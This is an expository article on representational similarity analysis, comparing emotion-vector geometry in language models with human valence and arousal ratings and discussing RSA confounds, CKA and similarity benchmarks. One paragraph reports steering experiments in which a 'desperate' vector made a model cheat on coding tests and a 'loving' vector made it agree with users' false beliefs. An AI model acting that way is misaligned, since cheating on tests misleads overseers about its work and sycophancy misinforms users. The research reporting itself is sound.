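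Sofroniew and colleagues used RSA to test whether the arrangement of emotion vectors stays the same from layer to layer. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of emotion vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers, then compared the resulting matrices, again using cosine similarity rather than tau. The arrangement was relatively stable, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. Because this comparison used no human data, it doesn't show whether the model's arrangement agrees with people's.

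Subtracting the average emotion makes the similarities average out near zero, which avoids the high scores a cosine comparator usually gives when all the entries are positive. Hollowell (2026) replicated the work with another model in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* and found that using Pearson correlation instead of cosine changed the scores by at most 0.00004.

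### What the words alone explain

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the human-like arrangement surprising, because they expected that a simple embeddings model might show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words. They therefore treated the result as a check that the vectors capture emotion.

Hollowell tested this expectation in Gemma 2 27B, an open model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones. For the baseline, he took Gemma's input embeddings, which no layer had processed yet, and averaged them over the words of each story. The table compares this baseline with layer 31 of 46.

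| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity to layer 31's matrix | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Much of the arrangement is therefore present in word choice. A story about fear uses different words than a story about joy, even if it never names the emotion. The exception is arousal, where most of the match with the human ratings seems to come from the network's layers.

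The correlations at layer 31 are close to Claude's 0.81 and 0.66. With 45 words, the 95% confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal) are too wide to tell whether either model matches people better. But the results do show that the arrangement requires neither training as an assistant nor anything specific to Claude's network.

### Three ways to compare emotions with ratings

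Researchers have three main ways to compare a layer with human norms, and each depends on a different choice.

| Design | What the score measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating axes | Whether one component follows one rating | The direction of each component |
| Procrustes alignment | How well one map fits the other after rotation | The dimensions kept for the map |
| Comparing distance matrices | Whether the same pairs are near and far | Everything that affects the distances |

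Correlating axes is the method most sensitive to direction. Suppose valence and arousal were uncorrelated and equally spread, and a layer reproduced the human map perfectly, but its components lay at 45 degrees to the human axes. Each component would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with valence and either 0.71 or -0.71 with arousal.

### Why the arousal axis moves

Results vary much more between studies for arousal than for valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) derived vectors for 171 emotions in two smaller open models, using nine stories per emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used existing texts labelled with 27 emotions and compared the components with the model's own ratings of the emotion words.

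| Model | Emotions in the PCA | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The values in the top two rows come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The values in the other rows are the highest across layers, which tends to inflate them.

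The variation is partly due to the stories used. The arousal values for Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B are based on stories that Gemma wrote. When Apertus wrote the stories, the highest values were only 0.21 and 0.17. The values therefore depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which of the two processed them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity.

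The arousal result also depends on which emotions are included. Hollowell ran the PCA on all 171 emotions and computed the 0.67 correlation on the 45 that have human ratings. When he refitted the PCA on those 45 alone, arousal no longer corresponded to the second component. The same happened in two-thirds of random sets of 27 emotions, where the median correlation was 0.43. For this reason, Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

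The vectors for the 45 emotions are the same in both analyses, so only the axes have changed. In the full set, the second and third components account for similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%). When two components are this close in variance, a small change in the data can mix them. The second and third components together correlate with arousal at 0.75, more strongly than the second does alone.

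Sun and colleagues fitted a regression to several components instead of relying on one, which raised the correlation for arousal from 0.54 to 0.87. But a regression with several weights can fit 27 ratings well partly by chance. On the words in the NRC-VAD lexicon, the fitted axes correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack, so this test may underestimate how well the axis captures arousal.

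Even the valence axis can move while the arrangement of emotion concepts stays largely the same. In Gemma-4-E4B, with one set of stories, the first component's correlation with valence fell from a peak of 0.79 to near zero by layer 18. Yet the CKA similarity of the whole arrangement was at least 0.73 between any two layers.

A small change in variance could produce this pattern. Suppose the emotions in a layer vary along only two uncorrelated directions, valence with a standard deviation of 1.00 and arousal with 0.95. The first component is then valence. If the next layer swaps the two values, the first component becomes arousal, and its correlation with valence drops from 1 to 0. But the distance between any two emotions changes by at most about 5%.

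### Rotating one map onto the other

Procrustes alignment removes the dependence on direction by rotating one map to fit the other. Let Y hold the human coordinates, with one row per emotion, and let X hold the coordinates from a two-dimensional map of the layer. After centring both, the analyst finds the rotation or reflection R and the scale a that minimise

‖aXR − Y‖²

which is the sum of squared distances between matching points. The score is

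R² = 1 − ‖aXR − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

the share of variance in the human coordinates that the fitted map explains. A layer that reproduces the human map at an angle of 45 degrees gets a perfect score of 1.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used this method on models that classified Reddit comments by emotion. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear probe to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy on held-out comments as the distance. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the distances into a two-dimensional map, which they aligned with ANEW, another set of human norms, using 17 emotions. To test significance, they shuffled the labels 2,000 times, repeating the alignment each time.

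The alignment was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two, two and four significant layers, respectively. The result also held when the cosine distance between average activations replaced probe accuracy.

However, the number of significant layers doesn't show how close the match is. A good fit for valence alone could make a layer significant. The alignment can rotate the map, so the directions of its axes don't matter, but the analyst still has to choose which two dimensions to keep. If arousal lies mostly along a third dimension, a two-dimensional map loses most of it before the alignment begins.

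In all three models, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. Human ratings often have a similar shape. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* notes that the words and pictures used in experiments tend to form a U or a boomerang instead of filling the circle. Very pleasant and very unpleasant things are usually more arousing than neutral ones.

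### What a distance matrix avoids and what it hides

An analyst can compute a distance matrix without naming axes or making a two-dimensional map, because rotation doesn't change the distances. The Euclidean distance between "afraid" and "calm" is also the same whether the analysis includes 45 emotions or 171, but the cosine distance changes if the analyst subtracts the average of 45 emotions instead of 171.

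However, the score doesn't show which dimension produced the agreement. A network could place the four emotions in the invented example by valence alone, with "joyful" and "calm" 0.1 apart and "afraid" and "sad" 0.2 apart. Its distances would still have a tau of 0.60 with the full reference matrix. A network that used only arousal would have a tau of 0.07. Valence varies more among these four words, so it largely determines which pairs are farthest apart.

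Hollowell's baseline shows the same problem in a real network. The input embeddings' matrix has a similarity of 0.88 to layer 31's but, unlike layer 31's, hardly matches arousal. Two layers can therefore be very similar overall and still differ greatly on one dimension.

Distances also include everything else the layer represents. In Gemma 2 27B, the first two components account for 40% of the variance among the emotion vectors, so the other components contribute 60% of the average squared distance. Some of that may be real information about emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, as *A Review of Emotion Recognition Using Physiological Signals* points out, so a map of valence and arousal can't separate them well. A network that does separate them would get a lower similarity score as a result. Researchers often add a third dimension, dominance, which is how much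 control a person has in the situation.

Emotion categories may also capture structure that a few dimensions miss. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, had two AI models make millions of odd-one-out judgments about 2,180 emotional videos. The vectors fitted to these judgments mainly reflected emotion categories, with some features of continuous dimensions. In an RSA with fMRI data from five people, the model that processed the videos directly matched brain activity better than human ratings did. But the human judgments in this comparison were simulated from earlier ratings, so the result doesn't show that the model would outperform people's own odd-one-out choices.

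### Comparing the emotion geometry of different models

Researchers can also use distance matrices to compare models with each other. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, gave twelve models the same short passages about 21 emotions. Across five model families, the Spearman correlations between the cosine distance matrices ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Hollowell found much of the arrangement in the words alone, so the shared passages may explain part of this agreement.

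The method used to derive the vectors can affect the results more than the choice of model. Jeong compared vectors derived from passages given to a model with vectors derived from text the model generated, and found a correlation of only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree because they derived the vectors differently.

In a sixth family, the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which had no chat training, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. This does not necessarily mean that it organises emotions differently, because its activation vectors nearly all point in the same direction, and Jeong considers cosine comparisons unreliable in such cases.

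### How to build a test with tau

None of these studies reports a Kendall's tau between a language model's emotion distances and human valence and arousal. Hollowell has released the Gemma vectors and the human ratings for the 45 shared emotions, so anyone could compute it as follows:

1. Choose a layer in advance, such as layer 31, and take its vectors for the 45 emotions.
2. Compute the distance between every two vectors, which gives 990 entries.
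3. Compute the distance between the same emotions in the human coordinates. Make two further matrices, one from the differences in valence and one from the differences in arousal.
4. Calculate tau-a between the network's matrix and each of the three human matrices, using all 489,555 comparisons.
5. Shuffle the 45 emotion labels to test significance, and resample the emotions to estimate the uncertainty.
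6. Repeat the test with the input embeddings, to see how much the network's layers add.

Each part of this test has a precedent in research on people. *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals* uses Spearman's correlation to compare brain recordings with a reference matrix made from differences in average valence ratings for 900 stimuli. *Decoding spatiotemporal features of emotional body language in social interactions* uses tau-a to compare matrices for emotion categories, valence categories and features of body movement.

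The separate matrices for valence and arousal show which dimension accounts for the agreement. Unlike the combined matrix, they also don't require choosing how much a one-point difference in arousal should count relative to one in valence.

Tau-a suits this test because the three human matrices may have different numbers of ties. A moderate value would not necessarily be a poor result, because much of the distance between emotion vectors comes from other components. Averaged norms also provide no noise ceiling to judge the score against.

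### Causal role and feeling

A match with human ratings doesn't show that the model uses this arrangement of emotion vectors. To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it processes text. They asked Claude to choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

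Other vectors affected behaviour that matters for safety. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem, even when its text showed no sign of desperation. The "loving" vector made it more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

These experiments are evidence that individual directions have a causal role, but they don't test whether the distances between emotions matter. "Blissful" could affect a choice even if its distance from "calm" had no effect. Models with similar geometry can also behave differently. In Jeong's study, the emotion matrices of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, but the two models had opposite profiles on a test of compliance. Qwen changed its answers more readily, while Llama followed procedures more consistently.

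Matching the human norms does not show whether a model feels anything. The norms record what people think words such as "terrified" mean, and people can rate that word without being terrified. A model that matches the norms has therefore matched people's knowledge of emotion concepts, which it could learn from human writing.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the effects on behaviour "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. The vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant that the model portrays. They also mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, whereas a person who gets terrible news usually stays sad while reading something cheerful. The researchers found no lasting emotional state of the assistant in the activations, although they could not rule out one that their method missed.

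## Why matching geometry need not mean matching computation

RSA compares how two systems arrange the same items, but not how they compute those arrangements. A network can therefore match people's judgments of a property it doesn't encode, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different dissimilarity matrices. Researchers have demonstrated both problems in networks whose computations they know.

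### When one feature stands in for another

Suppose a layer encodes only weight, on a scale where each step of 1 is a tenfold increase. On this scale, using typical weights in kilograms, the cat is at 0.6, the dog at 1.5, the car at 3.2 and the truck at 4.0. The table compares the distances between these values with the reference from the running example, which records how machine-like each item is.

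| Pair | Machine-likeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| cat-dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| car-truck | 2 | 0.8 |
| dog-car | 5 | 1.7 |
| cat-car | 6 | 2.6 |
| dog-truck | 7 | 2.5 |
| cat-truck | 8 | 3.4 |

Only two of the 15 comparisons are discordant, so tau is 0.73 (Pearson 0.96), compared with 0.60 for the original network in the running example. The layer encodes nothing about machines. It scores higher because the vehicles in this set happen to be heavy and the animals light.

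Suppose we replace the dog with an elephant (3.7) and the car with a bicycle (1.2), and people place the new items at the same points on the machine-likeness scale as the old ones. The layer still encodes weight exactly as before, but tau falls to −0.33 and Pearson to −0.39.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call such features second-order confounds. Unlike an ordinary confound, which only accompanies the feature under study, a second-order confound also reproduces that feature's pattern of distances. The paper calls the misleading match a mimic effect, and the change in score when a different set of items is used a modulation effect.

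The first demonstration of both effects used two simple systems, one that compares points by straight-line distance and one that compares them by their angle from the origin. When the points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), distant points also lay in different directions, and the two systems' distance matrices correlated strongly. When the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), both lay in the same direction, so the angle could not separate them and the correlation was low. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all gave this result. Choosing tau over Pearson does not remove the misleading match, because the two systems' distances do agree on the first set of points.

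### Networks that classify by a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then created a mimic effect in image-recognition networks. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories such as dogs and ships, and others on copies of those images with an added pixel whose position revealed the category. The pixel networks classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present but performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely on it.

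In one version, the researchers searched for ten pixel positions whose pairwise distances matched the normal network's distances between categories (Spearman above 0.90). On images with the pixel, the Spearman correlation between the two kinds of network was close to the noise ceiling and about as high as between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances or reversed them. On images without the pixel, all the correlations were low.

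The next experiment used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a 5 by 5 pixel patch to the images, positioned to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' brains. Networks that relied on the patch matched the brain data as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. The supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two (p = 0.38). When the researchers compared individual images instead of category averages, the networks that relied on the patch scored higher. The monkeys had seen only the original images, so the patch could not have affected their brain activity.

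In the last experiment, the researchers placed the pixels without using any brain data, to address the objection that a real confound is unlikely to match brain data so well by accident. The images showed the same kinds of faces, bodies and objects as in the 2014 comparison of 37 models with IT. The researchers placed the pixels for animate categories closer to one another than to those for inanimate ones, and the pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. On 92 test images, these networks matched human IT about as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference). With random pixel positions, the score was significantly lower.

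Many visual features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for example, are more similar to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to an airplane. A network that uses texture and a brain that uses shape could therefore produce similar matrices. The same could be true of the 2014 comparison.

These experiments show that confounds can produce scores as high as those of normal networks, but not that they did so in any published comparison. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in a later version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they argue that such confounds "likely exist" in current and past datasets.

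### What partial correlation can correct

If the analyst suspects a particular confound and can measure it, partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains once that confound is taken into account. Let x be the list of dissimilarities in the layer, y the reference of interest and z the suspected confound. The partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose that, over a larger set of items, the layer's distances correlate at 0.80 with differences in weight, and differences in weight correlate at 0.75 with differences in machine-likeness. If the layer matches machine-likeness only through weight, we expect its distances to correlate with differences in machine-likeness at 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. An analyst who tested only machine-likeness would probably report a strong match. But the partial correlation with machine-likeness is 0 after controlling for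 weight, while the partial correlation with weight is still 0.66 after controlling for machine-likeness.

However, controlling for a poorly measured confound removes only part of its effect. If the analyst has only rough estimates of weight, whose differences correlate at 0.80 with the true differences, the correlations with weight fall from 0.80 to 0.64 for the layer and from 0.75 to 0.60 for machine-likeness. The partial correlation between the layer and machine-likeness is then 0.35 instead of 0, even though the layer encodes nothing about machines.

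Kendall's tau makes this correction less reliable. Partial tau uses the same formula, with tau in place of r. For bivariate normal data, the three correlations in the example convert to taus of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.41, which give a partial tau of 0.13 instead of 0. Partial Spearman's rho is 0.01, so rho is the better choice here for a rank-based analysis.

Partial correlation also can't correct for features that nobody has thought to measure. Dujmović and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with natural photographs, which contain too many features to list.

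### Choosing items and comparing models

It is better to choose items for which the competing references disagree. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, activity that seems to represent ripeness may represent colour. With a variety that can be green when ripe, the researchers can vary the two separately and check whether the activity still carries information about ripeness among apples of the same colour.

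Statistical correction is a weak substitute for such a design. In the original four-item example, weight explains 92% of the variance in the machine-likeness distances, which leaves only 8% for distinguishing the two features. The analyst should check the correlation between the two reference matrices, because two features can be uncorrelated across items and still have correlated distances.

Testing on new items helps only if the new items break the confound. Adding more cats, dogs, cars and trucks would give much the same tau, and resampling the original items would not reveal the problem either. The elephant and the bicycle reveal it because they reverse the usual relation between weight and machine-likeness: the elephant is a heavy animal and the bicycle is a light machine. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend testing on more varied datasets, manipulating images in controlled experiments,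 and using "controversial stimuli", which are designed so that different models make contrasting predictions.

Comparing several models is more informative than testing one against zero, because nearly any two representations of the same images correlate slightly. In the weight example, a second reference for weight would score a perfect 1 and show that the machine-likeness result was a by-product of weight. But the comparison can't identify weight if it isn't among the candidates. The best-scoring model may also score higher because it captures a confound better than the others do. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, discusses the argument that one model's advantage in predicting data does not meet even the weakest standard of evidence, which requires a test that could have shown the claim to be false.

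### The dispute over vision models

The pixel experiments are part of a wider dispute over whether deep networks are good models of human vision. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that networks predict brain data well mainly in studies that don't try to rule out confounds. They cite findings by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that RSA scores drop greatly after theoretically motivated changes to the images.

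Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, point out that networks, unlike earlier theories, perform visual tasks and make testable predictions for any input, so researchers can test them on both natural images and designed experiments. In their view, the research programme makes progress through the failures of particular networks. Schrimpf and co-authors object that critics dispute the networks' place as the leading models without offering alternatives, and avoid the public benchmarks on which models can be compared.

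The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Bowers and colleagues say that they never proposed abandoning deep networks and that modifying them is one approach they recommend. Dujmović and colleagues consider RSA useful for comparing data with matrices built from explicit hypotheses, such as differences in brightness. They object to inferring a shared mechanism when the reference is itself a complex system, such as a brain responding to photographs.

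Another defence is that if a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, two systems with the same distances between concepts represent the same things, whatever features produced those distances. Churchland saw Laakso and Cottrell's work as a decisive reply to Fodor and Lepore on this point. Fodor and Lepore answered that even identical arrangements can mean different things. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Both would put the dog in the same position but represent different facts about it.

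Even a researcher who accepts the relational view can find the modulation effect a problem, because two systems may have the same geometry for one set of images but not for another. Grujičić adds in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as the shared one, and that nothing settles which of these mechanisms is relevant to recognising objects.

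### Why easy features dominate the distances

Conversely, networks with the same abilities can look different. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of lists of 32 inputs, each zero or one. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

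The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each feature explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%, although the network has to make the same kind of yes-or-no decision about each.

A difference in variance has an even larger effect on a Pearson comparison of matrices. If the easy feature has ten times the variance, it adds 10 units to the squared distance between two items that differ in it, while the hard feature adds 1. The table shows how the network's squared distances would then compare with two category references, one for each feature. It assumes many items, with both features balanced and independent. The "other variation" is random differences added to the squared distances, with a standard deviation of 3 units.

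| Comparator | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, no other variation | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| tau-a, no other variation | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pearson, with other variation | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| tau-a, with other variation | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The highest possible tau-a here is 0.50 because of the ties. In the ideal case, tau reflects the hard feature better than Pearson does, because when two pairs are equal on the easy feature, the hard feature alone determines their order. But modest variation from other sources can change that order enough to remove the advantage.

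The imbalance arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. Its share of the variance also keeps growing long after it has been learned, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers also counted the different ways a network can encode the four inputs.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The bias sometimes favours harder features, as in one type of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. So an analyst can't correct the scores by assuming that the easiest feature is always overrepresented.

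### Two ways to compute the same function

Networks that compute the same hard function can represent their inputs differently. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. Network A computes it with one unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both are 1", then subtracts the second from the first. Network B has one unit for "only X is 1" and another for "only Y is 1", and adds them.

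| Inputs X, Y | XOR | Units in A | Units in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The squared distances between the six pairs of rows, in order, are (1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1) in A and (1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1) in B. Their Pearson correlation is −1, and so is their tau-b. A third network that only outputs X has the distances (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), which have a correlation of 0 with those of both A and B. By either measure, each XOR network is therefore more similar to a network that can't compute XOR than to the other network that can.

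Lampinen and colleagues found a milder version of this in trained networks. They trained five networks on each pair of features and compared them using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Cosine distances gave similar results. In the follow-up, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard one.

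This also affects the noise ceiling, which depends on how well people's matrices agree. If people compute something important in incompatible ways, the disagreement counts as noise and lowers the ceiling, so a model could reach it with the easy features alone. The same bias may help explain why very different networks often match brain data about equally well, since they could all share the simplest features. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not know whether brains have the same bias.

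An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted at every step. The stored numbers encode each intermediate result, but ordinary analysis of them would not reveal it. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learning systems tend towards simpler codes.

Using a different comparison measure is unlikely to solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance altogether would give weight to directions that contain only noise. Fitting weights to the features can strengthen a weak feature, but only if the analyst has a reference that depends on that feature.

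### Intervening on the representation

Interventions can show whether a weakly represented feature matters to the network. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them, much like the steering experiments with emotion vectors. On every test item, they could reverse the network's answer about either the easy or the hard feature without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its two values lie closer together. Its small share of the distances between representations therefore did not mean that the network made little use of it.

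But researchers can only intervene on features they have already found, usually with methods that favour high variance. In one experiment, reducing a network's activations to their two main components left its accuracy on the easy feature perfect but lowered its accuracy on the hard feature to chance. An analyst who looked only at those two components would never have tested the hard feature. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, which makes one mechanism look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the representations behind each part of it.

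### What follows from a high or a low score

A high score is evidence that a layer encodes a feature only if layers without that feature would probably score lower. On the original four items, a tau of 0.73 is no evidence that a layer encodes machine-likeness, because weight alone produces the same score. With the elephant and the bicycle, weight alone gives −0.33, so a tau of 0.73 would be evidence against weight as the explanation. A high score can still be useful when the mechanism doesn't matter, for instance if the aim is only to predict which items people will find similar, though the prediction may fail for different kinds of items.

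Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network trained on both features looks like the one trained only on the easy feature because the two do share a computation. This similarity doesn't show that they share all their computations.

A low score shows that two systems arrange the items differently under the chosen distance. They may still compute the same function, and both may represent a given feature, which a probe can test more directly. To judge a low score, the analyst can train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and compare them with one another. If copies that perform the same task equally well hardly match, a poor match with people is weak evidence that the network and people compute different things.

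## How RSA compares with other measures of representational similarity

RSA is one of many measures of how similar two representations are. A survey cited by Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, lists over thirty. These measures often produce different results for the same networks, so researchers have begun to test them on networks whose relations to one another they arranged or measured in advance.

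### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the main alternative to RSA in machine learning. Its linear version uses inner products between items instead of distances. Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row per item and each unit's mean over the items subtracted. Then K = XXᵀ contains the inner product of each pair of rows, and L is the corresponding matrix for the second system.

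CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all cells, including the diagonal, so CKA is the cosine similarity of two centred inner-product matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Williams shows that the choice between inner products and distances hardly matters. If K is the matrix of inner products, the squared Euclidean distance between items i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring the rows and columns of the squared-distance matrix leaves only −2K, so comparing two such matrices by cosine similarity gives exactly the linear CKA. The whitened cosine of Diedrichsen and colleagues also equals linear CKA when the distances are not cross-validated.

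Without centring, the scores can differ greatly. Suppose one layer places the cat at 0, the dog at 2 and the car at 1, while another places the cat and the dog at 0 and the car at 3. The squared distances for cat-dog, cat-car and dog-car are (4, 1, 1) in the first layer and (0, 9, 9) in the second.

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine of squared distances | 0.33 |
| Linear CKA | 0 |
| Pearson | −1 |
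| tau-b | −1 |

Williams gives an example of this kind and notes that the uncentred cosine can't fall below 1/3 for three points in a plane. CKA corrects that inflation, but it can't be negative, so it can't show that the two layers order the pairs in opposite ways.

Unlike CKA, rank comparators also ignore magnitudes. In the running example, linear CKA is 0.92 if the network's vectors all have the same length, compared with a rho of 0.77 and a tau of 0.60. Williams leaves rank comparators out of his proof because they are hard to analyse mathematically.

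In practice, different similarity measures often produce similar rankings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares alignment scores across brain regions. Scores from Pearson-based RSA correlated at 0.99 with those from Spearman-based RSA and at 0.91 with those from CKA. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a late visual area and lower ones to early visual cortex, which the study attributes to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant components.

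CKA has the same problem with the two XOR networks. The CKA between them is 0.20, but each has a CKA of 0.45 with the network that only outputs X, so each still looks more like a network that can't compute XOR than like the other XOR network.

### When wide layers look similar by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA is positive even for two unrelated layers, and that it grows with the number of units relative to the number of items. If all d units in each layer vary independently and equally, CKA for n items is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.98 for 100 items and 4,096 units. RSA with a correlation comparator avoids this problem.

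The diagonal causes this, because every item has a large inner product with itself in both layers, and in a wide layer these values dominate the matrix. Units in real layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, and corrected versions of CKA exist. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and the Pearson, Spearman and tau scores of the remaining entries average exactly 0 over all shuffles of the item labels, however wide the layers are.

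Gröger and colleagues correct any measure by shuffling the items and rescaling the score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. They applied this correction, which also accounted for the search over layers, to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Earlier work had found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models. After the correction, the correlation between capability and linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

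### Neighbours and topology

A nearest-neighbour measure finds the k items closest to each item in each system, then averages the overlap between the two lists across items. Jaccard similarity, for example, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items across the two lists. In the running example with k = 1, it is 1, because each animal's nearest item is the other animal and each vehicle's is the other vehicle in both systems. Unlike tau, such a measure never compares a distance among animals with one among vehicles, and it ignores everything beyond the nearest items. For unrelated layers, the expected share of common neighbours is k/(n − 1), regardless of layer width.

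Topological RSA keeps the dissimilarity matrix but transforms it to emphasise which items are neighbours. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) set every distance below a lower threshold l to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold u to 1. A distance d between the thresholds becomes (d − l)/(u − l). They argue that noise makes very small distances unreliable, and that once two items are easy to tell apart, moving them farther apart adds little.

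In the running example, thresholds of 2 and 5 for the reference line and 0.30 and 0.60 for the network turn both matrices into the two-category scheme. The matrices are then identical, but ties still limit tau-a to 0.53.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the transformed matrices could identify a brain region from other people's data, or a network layer from other copies of the network. The matrices did about as well as ordinary RSA, so discarding the extremes did little harm to accuracy but didn't clearly improve it. The transformed matrices are more clearly useful for questions about shape. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, arranged 40 imaginary items in two versions of a figure of eight. The strands met at the crossing in one version and were slightly apart in the other. The ordinary distance matrices of the two were nearly the same,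 but the shortest paths through neighbouring items differed, because the crossing creates a shortcut when the strands meet.

### The ReSi benchmark

The widest comparison so far is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*. It covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, language and images. A good measure should pass six tests:

- **Accuracy:** copies of a network with less similar representations should differ more in accuracy.
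- **Outputs:** they should also differ more in their individual predictions.
- **Random labels:** networks trained with the same share of random labels should be more similar to each other than to networks trained with a different share.
- **Shortcuts:** the same should hold for networks whose training data contained equally reliable artificial clues to the label.
- **Augmentation:** it should also hold for networks trained with the same amount of alteration to the inputs.
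- **Layer order:** layers close together in a network should be more similar than layers far apart.

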